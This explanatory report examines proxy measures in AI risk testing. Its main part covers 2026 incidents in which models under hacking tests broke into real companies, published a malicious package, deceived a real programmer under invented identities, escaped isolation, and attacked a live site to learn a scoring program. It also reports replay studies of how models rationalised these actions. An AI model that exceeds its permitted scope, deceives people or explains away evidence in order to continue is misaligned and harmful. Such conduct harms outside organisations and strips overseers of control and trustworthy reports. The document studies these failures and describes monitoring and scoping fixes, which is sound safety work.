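Hong and colleagues' trial used a harmless virus as a biological proxy, and the criterion for producing it was a second proxy. They counted copies of the virus's genetic material in each sample, which shows how much the participant had made but doesn't directly measure whether the virus could infect a cell. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the required amount to a fifth of the original to allow for the limited materials they had supplied. They couldn't have deliberately favoured either group at that point, but the change would have raised the pass rate if any samples fell between the two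 amounts.

Someone who produces a harmless virus has shown some of the skills needed to produce a dangerous one, but not that they could obtain the dangerous one, handle it without infecting themselves, or spread it. The dangerous virus may also be harder or easier to grow, so someone who fails with the harmless one might still succeed with the dangerous one.

Biological proxies are also useful for testing AI tools that design proteins or whole genomes. A protein's function depends partly on the shape its chain folds into. Researchers can use a second program to predict the shape of an AI-designed variant, then compare it with the original protein's. This is quick and cheap, but it only measures predicted structure. A small change in the wrong place can destroy a variant's function even if its overall shape is almost right. The variant might also fold differently in a real cell than the program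 predicted.

To find out whether a protein variant works, researchers have to make it and test it. For safety, they can use a harmless protein whose activity is easy to measure. Suppose a program predicts that 100 variants keep the original shape, and laboratory tests show that 30 of them work. Counting all 100 as successes would overstate the number of working proteins more than threefold. The measured 30% applies only to that harmless protein, so researchers would need to test several unrelated proteins before assuming that a similar share of dangerous variants would work.

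A similar test has succeeded with complete genomes. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026), a student newspaper article, describes how Arc Institute researchers used an AI model called Evo 2 to design new versions of a virus that infects bacteria and can't infect people. They built the most promising designs, put them into bacteria, and saw new viruses multiply. This is much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction that a design should work. Because the researchers selected which designs to build, their success rate would probably overstate how often an unselected design works. The original virus is also one of the best-studied in biology and needs only 11 genes, so success with it doesn't establish that the model could design a working virus that infects people.

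### Attitudes, clicks and payments

Persuasion is easier to test on people directly, because changing someone's mind about a minor matter does little harm. Researchers can measure a *stated attitude*, such as how strongly a person agrees with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They can also measure what people do, such as clicking a link or paying money.

Clicks, password entries and payments can each change without the others. Suppose a company sends 1,000 employees a harmless imitation of a phishing email, and 200 click on the link, 40 type in a password, and five agree to make a payment. An AI model then rewrites the email, and 400 people click. If the additional 200 are just curious and close the page, the click rate has doubled but the risk to passwords and money hasn't changed. A rewrite could also reduce clicks and increase payments, which would be consistent with Herley's argument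 about deliberately implausible scams. Clicks are a useful measure when clicking itself does damage, for example by installing malicious software. For theft, testers would do better to record whether people hand over a password or money.

A change in attitude can be a poor proxy for a change in behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI persuasion's effects on attitudes and behaviour were sometimes uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which are good at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

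In three of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people in the UK chatted by text about a policy with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement with the policy before and afterwards. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The models' main strength therefore seems to be the amount of information they can supply.

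### What a donation shows

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or, as a control, with a model about an unrelated subject.

People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was therefore more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between Claude and the canvassers, 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), is more certain. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave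 larger amounts.

The donations were a real effect, because participants gave a charity money they could have kept rather than only saying what they would do. But a donation is still a proxy for harmful persuasion. The cause was legitimate, the money was a small gift from the researchers, and participants could refuse without penalty. A fraudster has to persuade people to part with their own savings, usually while pretending to be someone else, and those people may check with a relative or a bank first. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ when the stakes are higher.

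The comparison with canvassers also depends on the setting, because they had to type every message live and couldn't paste in prepared text. Canvassers may do better when they can speak to people face to face. Beating them in typed chat is still good evidence about that medium, which many fraudsters also use.

Outside a study, an AI model would also have to get people's attention. The participants had signed up for a paid survey, and the median conversation about a donation lasted ten minutes. Most people can ignore a message from a stranger. But a model can contact far more people than a canvasser can, so even a low response rate could produce many victims.

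The effect may also fade. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers. In the policy experiments, the models' effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such fading would greatly reduce the harm from a political campaign that begins months before an election. It matters much less for fraud, because a victim who changes his mind a week after sending the money may not be able to get it back.

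Participants in the policy experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. This suggests that a model wouldn't lose much persuasive power by saying false things about policy. Donations of part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity don't test whether a model could keep up a false identity long enough to empty someone's bank account.

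## Test runs in which models acted on real systems

In 2026, several AI models told to attack simulated targets in tests also attacked real ones. They broke into companies, published malicious software and tried to deceive programmers. In the best-documented runs, they apparently never retrieved the secret they were looking for, so the tests would have scored those runs as failures.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This led Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found.

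### Four incidents in one partner's environments

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, it noticed that the search had missed some runs. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

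The four incidents happened in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular had built all the test environments. In every run, the model received a fictional scenario, a secret to retrieve, and a statement that it had no internet access. That statement was false, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the setup had left the machines online. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look.

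The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its released products, but they kept their safety training. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of propensity than a "helpful-only" model's would be. However, the situation was unusual, since Anthropic had told the models to break into something.

### A real company with a fictional company's name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right system without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a live web application.

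In one run, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, read their data, deleted one user's account and copied chat histories. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. The model attacked the same business in three other runs. Across the four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the business was real, but it assumed the business was part of the exercise. It also found user accounts with names like "ctf", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left. Traces like these could make a real website look even more like part of a test to the next model.

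### A malicious package on 15 machines

Mythos 5 had to hack a different fictional company. It found a document indicating that one of the company's users would periodically install a certain package, a bundle of ready-made code, from PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. No package with that name existed. If the model published a malicious package under that name, the user's machine would install it and the model would get the machine's credentials.

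Anthropic considers it plausible that the designers intended this solution, but isn't sure. The model used the real PyPI, though the same approach would have been a clever way to reach the intended target on a simulated copy.

Publishing to PyPI took most of the run. The model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, trying to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked.

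PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 real machines had installed and run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. Most were therefore probably prepared for hostile code. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

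The model published the package to attack its assigned target and did not single out a security company, but the method would affect anyone who installed the package.

### Two models that lost their targets

The other two incidents began when the simulated target stopped working. An unnamed research model that Anthropic uses internally worked on its task as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and concluded that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors in the same exercise.

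The systems belonged to unrelated organisations. The model got into one company's application with common techniques, such as reading passwords from a page the company had left exposed. It downloaded files and installed a script that gave it remote control. Later it recognised the name of a real company, judged that the system was out of scope, and stopped. In replays, which the next section describes, it usually continued.

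In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. This made the task impossible, which the model recognised. It tried to end the run with a command that Anthropic had provided for the purpose, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to end the run seven more times.

In between, it kept looking for a way to continue. It got into an outside organisation's machine, found a password in a file, and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

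### AISI's tests with open internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that it had not sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

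In the most serious case, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Mythos 5 came across a web domain in the simulated network's records. While searching online, it found a real programmer whose email address happened to use the same domain. It concluded that infecting his open-source project, myNetwork, would give it control of a machine in the range.

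The model submitted a change to the project that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malware. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed and publicly warned the programmer. The model denied the accusation and altered the code. It then used a second invented identity to post a supposedly independent review vouching for the change. It also sent deceptive emails to the programmer and another developer, some with malicious downloads.

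The programmer rejected the change. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the run then ended because it ran out of time.

Mythos 5 kept up two false identities with people who suspected they were false, something the donation experiment didn't test. The deception failed, but the student later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the replies had made him doubt his own conclusion. He resolved that doubt by running the code in an isolated environment. One uncontrolled episode can't show how often such deception would work.

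AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but some had real effects. A programmer and a student spent time dealing with the attack, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to remove what the model left behind. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model briefly had access to the isolated environment where someone tested its code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

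GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, attacked the right target but used real companies' services to do so without permission. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model registered accounts with six outside internet services, getting past four tests meant to keep out automated programs. It used the services to expose a malicious server that would attack the simulated target from the internet. The attack failed because of a technical mistake.

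AISI's runs also affected one another, as RAND's had. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its GitHub login details for other agents attempting the same challenge, and later agents used them.

### OpenAI, Meta and other developers

OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

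METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked for ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents therefore attacked a real company in pursuit of a score. This did not require them to mistake the company for the simulated target, so better fictional names would not have prevented it.

This account of their motive depends heavily on the agents' records, which may be unreliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. On the legal consequences, PBS reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that he and 14 others have asked the company to preserve its documents.

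A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* identifies the model as Muse Spark.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that a few of its customers were involved in the case of the mistaken company name. Paubox quotes OpenAI as saying that Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers using the same environment. The Next Web sees these incidents as a weakness in the supply of tests rather than a series of separate model failures. That explains the open connections, but not why one model stopped when it recognised a real company and another carried on.

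Irregular's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's on one point. Irregular says the issue came from a single scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular also says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it doesn't give the number of simulations or incidents, so readers can't work out how many times models attacked real systems.

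### Score and effect in each case

The table applies the three questions from the first section to these cases. Copying private data counts as a real effect even if the original stays in place, because the owner no longer controls who sees it.

| Case | Criterion met? | Anything real affected? | Intended target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the similar name (four runs) | No in the run studied most closely; not reported for the others | Yes: the model copied data and deleted an account | No |
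| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Not reported; the session timed out during a further attempt | Yes: the code ran on 15 machines, and the model entered a company's database | No; it aimed at the fictional company but hit others |
| Anthropic's research model | Not reported; the target had shut down | Yes: the model took control of a company's application | No |
| Early Opus 4.6 | No; the target was unreachable | Yes: the model took over a machine and read personal information | No |
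| Mythos 5 and myNetwork, at AISI | No | Yes, but AISI knows of no harm | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Not reported | Yes, slightly: the model opened accounts with outside services | Yes, but through services it had no permission to use |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Not reported | Yes: the agents broke into live systems | No |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not reported | Yes: the model hacked a company | Not reported |

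None of these cases is a confirmed pass. The scores alone gave no reason to investigate, and for a time nobody did. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

The break-ins are also not evidence of exceptional skill. Anthropic found only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, in its first three incidents. Irregular says most leading models could easily have attacked the business with the similar name, because it lacked several common protections.

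Still, the break-ins provide evidence of a kind "The Last Ones" couldn't, because Opus 4.7 and the research model got into live companies from outside. When Anthropic first reported its incidents, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This is evidence that the simulated results carry over to real targets with weak protection. It is little evidence about the average company, since the research model scanned thousands of addresses before it got into one.

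### Names that someone else owns

When Irregular invents a company, it normally checks that no real one has the same name. In this case, the check missed a little-known domain. A single check would not be enough anyway, because somebody can register the name after the test is built. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run.

Testers can more safely use domain names with endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model may recognise such an ending as a sign of a test. Testers who want a more realistic address can register an ordinary domain themselves and keep control of it.

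Neither method would have prevented all the confusion. Irregular mentions a run in which a model moved to another website whose name was only somewhat similar. AISI's model drew the wrong conclusion from a shared email domain, without confusing any names. A model that can search the whole internet will sometimes find a coincidence, so reserved names work best together with isolation.

### Scope that nobody wrote down

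Irregular says the model's instructions in the scenario with the mistaken name included the target's name and its addresses in the simulated network. Anthropic says its prompts never specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because giving a model an address specifies where to start but doesn't establish that everything else is off limits. In a capture-the-flag task, looking elsewhere is often the right thing to do.

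A useful scope therefore needs to list the systems and accounts the model may touch and rule out all others. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had made the scope clear. This is most plausible for Opus 4.7, which mistook a real business for part of the exercise.

AISI's cases suggest that the scope should also cover methods. AISI hadn't told the models not to deceive people or use the open internet against them, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. SC Media reports that AISI is now reviewing its prompts and thinks clearer limits, including explicitly discouraging models from deceiving real people, might help.

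Limiting the methods a model may use also limits what a test can measure. If the model may not deceive anyone, testers can't learn whether it would get into a company by tricking an employee. They can still test this by supplying simulated employees, as Irregular does in CyScenarioBench.

A written scope is also only an instruction. If a model ignores it, the machines still need to stop the model from reaching anyone.

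### A false statement about the internet

Anthropic told the models that they were offline, which gave them a reason to treat every system they could reach as simulated. Partly because of this, Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, it withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed, because the models had explained away a lot of evidence that the internet was real.

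The false statement can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also attacked real people in AISI's tests, where AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet.

Testers can avoid this problem by checking the isolation of every machine in the test before they describe that isolation to the model. Anthropic's research model had no direct internet connection, but could get online through the machines it was attacking. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during its task. Checking only the model's own machine could have missed both routes. Testers should also check isolation under the settings used in the actual run, since a firewall rule that works in one configuration may be missing from another.

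Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, but a model may need far less than the whole internet. If it only needs to download tools, testers can provide local copies or allow connections to a short list of websites. Anthropic could also have used a simulated package registry to see whether Mythos 5 could carry out its plan, which would have avoided exposing anyone else's machines.

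AISI says it will now require a positive reason for internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer network controls into its ranges. While it investigated, it stopped the related tests and suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other powerful models.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

Several models went outside the test after the intended route was no longer available. The research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target. AISI made some of its runs harder by mistakenly giving models on the harder range the prompt for the easier one. In a number of runs, the prompt led the model to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits.

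AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But it also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had all the instructions it needed, so making a task solvable doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Broken tasks also distort the scores. If the target has shut down, a failed run doesn't measure the model's skill, so testers should discard it. They can check throughout the run that the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

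Models also need a way to give up. Opus 4.6's exit command didn't work, and the model attacked an outside organisation between attempts to stop. Testers can try the command themselves before the run, which takes much less effort than any of the other precautions.

### Watching runs as they happen

AISI discovered its incident when general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records.

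Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker, for example by running a password attack on the simulated server. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in such a test, and that the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. It would be easier to watch where the traffic goes and treat any connection to an unlisted address as suspicious, however harmless it looks.

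Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its search. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes it made in the month after its first report. Monitors now halt a test or training run if a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

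Anthropic has also added a deliberately broken capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests. The only solution is on a simulated internet, outside the systems the model is permitted to use, so a model that achieves proxy success by solving the task has misbehaved.

AISI is building monitors that can block an action during a run. By early August, it had also searched about 40,000 older records. Later that month, METR (2026) reported that an initial search of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

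Most public information about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests or trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to records and staff, for an extendable initial period of eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of a different document. That review was based only on Anthropic's written report, without the access promised for the investigation.

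## Replays and simulated copies of those incidents

Mythos 5 attacked real companies and people while writing that they were part of a simulation. A model that writes the same thing in a simulated test is correct, so it is unclear whether its attacks there are evidence of what it would do to real targets.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and AISI re-ran parts of the incidents and built simulated copies of them. This work studied propensity rather than capability, like the alignment tests that UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes.

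*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested or that its surroundings are simulated. A test can overstate the danger if the model attacks more freely than it would in reality because it thinks the target is fake, or understate it if the model holds back because it suspects its good behaviour is being tested.

### How a replay works

Anthropic has a complete record of the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. To replay it, researchers delete everything after a chosen point, such as action 67, just before the model committed to its plan. They then edit what remains, for example by adding certificate details to a server's reply to make the server look more like a real one. The model continues from the edited record. Another AI model generates the replies from websites and tools, so nothing reaches the internet.

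The researchers repeat this many times, with and without the edit, and a language model checks which continuations contain the harmful action. If 40 of 100 unedited replays contain it and only 10 of 100 edited ones do, the edit probably caused the drop, since nothing else differed. The original run can't provide this evidence because it happened only once, with all its clues present.

A replay can't show how often a model would reach the chosen point in a fresh run. It also starts from a record in which the model may already have misbehaved, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may partly be continuing that pattern. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edits more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both sides of a comparison.

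### Evidence of reality and evidence of permission

In September 2026, Anthropic published replays of its first three incidents. The table gives results for two of the models. "Went ahead" means that Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment, or that Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in any way, including reading public pages.

| Model | Edit to the record | Replays that went ahead |
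|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, at action 67 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, at action 67 | Signs that the server is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the server is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that forbids access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction that forbids access | 0% |

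Signs of a real server changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but it went ahead just as often. The share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. In one replay, it wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless.

Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when the server's reply said outright that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The model therefore took some account of whether its target was real, but it went ahead unless it was practically certain that the target was real. A careful human tester would stop and ask whenever there was a reasonable chance of affecting a stranger.

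Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real, so more evidence of that gave it no new reason to stop. Evidence that it had no permission to attack did change its behavior. After the notice appeared on the site, nearly all the remaining activity was reading. The share of replays in which the model scanned the site, tried to get past a login or changed something fell from 21% to 2%.

Anthropic also added a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action, it stopped in 40%. It never stopped without a reminder. Instructions seem to have less effect as the model builds on its own recent work, which is a problem in runs that last well over a thousand actions. These replays can't show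 whether stating the scope clearly at the start would have prevented the behavior that led to the harmful action.

The third model, Anthropic's internal research model, had stopped in the original run after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth, but the original record alone would have given too favourable an impression of the model.

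This model behaved very differently when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault made the task impossible. With this instruction, in replays from the point where its target had shut down, the model gave up every time within four turns.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July reading

Anthropic's July account, which treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, relied on the models' written statements that their targets belonged to the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

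One reason came from a test of how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each reply that the original had received from websites and tools during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the replies probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real after only three of its actions, or about 1%. It treated what it saw as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and didn't address the question after the rest.

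This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The original model had also read in its instructions that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to suspect a simulation. That reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, but the model became less likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems. When Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked about this possibility, the model acknowledged it in up to 88% of answers around the time it settled on the malicious package, but almost never by the time it published the package.

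The model's answers also contradicted one another. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. When asked this kind of question after admitting some chance of harm, it went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

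Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It doesn't claim that Mythos 5 was lying. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its attempts to read the model's internal state found only weak hints of unspoken doubt. Training may also have contributed, because much of it took place in simulated settings and the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

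### Replays of the attack on a programmer

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malware into a real programmer's project. This was a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they trust. According to Kumari, Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. The original attack was therefore not a rare outcome for Mythos 5, at least from that point onwards. Three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays.

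*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model from submitting the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of the task with a summary and works from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the programmer's account was older than the exercise, that nothing connected him to the simulated network, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

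They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, and counted a replay as an attack if the model harmed the project, tried to, or prepared to. In separate runs, they also asked the model whether going ahead was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When given all 16, it still attacked in all 25 replays, which puts the true attack rate at 86% or higher with 95% confidence. After the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

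Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three, but the instruction stopped the other 22, so it was far more effective than the 16 clarifications. The summary was also contradictory by then. It still listed ways to continue the attack among the model's next steps, alongside the statements that the programmer was real and off limits. A model working from contradictory notes should ask or stop, but its failure to do so is weaker evidence than disobeying a clear instruction from its user would be.

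Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 didn't attack. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

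This gap could mean that a model understands the harm and goes ahead anyway, or that it doesn't think about harm until somebody asks. The models' written reasoning gives some support to the second explanation, since only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about training needed to test this.

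When Mythos 5 did argue that the programmer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. In 90% of its answers on the subject, it cited as evidence a file in his project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the date was correct. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the programmer was fake.

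Mythos 5 also became more likely to call him fake as its attack went on. Opus 5, which the researchers used as a judge, found that what Mythos 5 saw during those replays suggested he was real in 18 of 25 cases and fake in only one. This is consistent with Mythos 5 fitting its conclusions to its plans. Roughly the same thing happened in the original run, where, according to iTnews, the model reasoned that GitHub was probably real but still treated the programmers on it as part of the test.

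### Simulated copies

A simulated copy starts a new run in an invented setting that resembles the incident. An AI model, called the auditor, plays the outside world. Researchers can use this design to measure how often a model gets from an ordinary starting point to an attack, which they can't do with a replay. They can also compare models without making one continue another's misbehaviour.

Anthropic's simulated copy, which it has added to its pre-release tests, is a deliberately broken task that can't be solved within its scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI built 100 scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target, and measured how often the model then delivered malicious code to somebody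 outside the task without being asked to.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Delivered malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No result | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No result | 7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | No result | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | No result | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both copies by a wide margin, so that result probably doesn't depend on the details of either. The absolute rates clearly do depend on those details. Opus 5's rate was 31% in Anthropic's copy and 1% in the other, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action. Anthropic's auditor also tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic says its rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack someone in ordinary use.

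Opus 5 often continued the attack in AISI's replays, which began after Mythos 5 had already posted a malicious message to the programmer, but it almost never delivered malicious code in the simulated copies, where it started fresh. AISI counted preparation as an attack in its replays, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because Opus 5 was more likely to continue an attack already under way than to start one.

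A model can also have a low rate for reasons other than restraint. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't deliver an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to register an account. The other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

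Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a simulated enclosure during ordinary programming work, rather than in hacking tests. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra and recognised simulations

In AISI's study, GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters against hacking were turned off for every model in the study.

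In 89% of runs, Astra also wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%. Astra might have behaved differently in a real hacking exercise with real internet access, so AISI left it out of the main replay results.

On the other hand, the attacks broke the rules of the task even if everything was simulated. Also, 99% of Astra's attacking runs contained some reasoning about real-world consequences, which the model would have had little reason to consider if it had been sure that nothing was real. The certainty it expressed may not have been complete, or it may have raised the possibility of harm only to dismiss it.

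Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of AISI's scenarios. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at noticing tests, and AISI says that it can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

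### Whether belief in a simulation cancels the evidence

The argument for discounting these attacks is that attacking a fake target harms nobody. In every run of Anthropic's copy that contained severe harm, the model had treated the whole environment as fake or, in 24% of Mythos 5's cases, only the people in it. Anthropic accepts that if a copy contains clear signs that it is fake, such as messages obviously written by an AI model, the model's conclusion is justified and its behaviour is less worrying.

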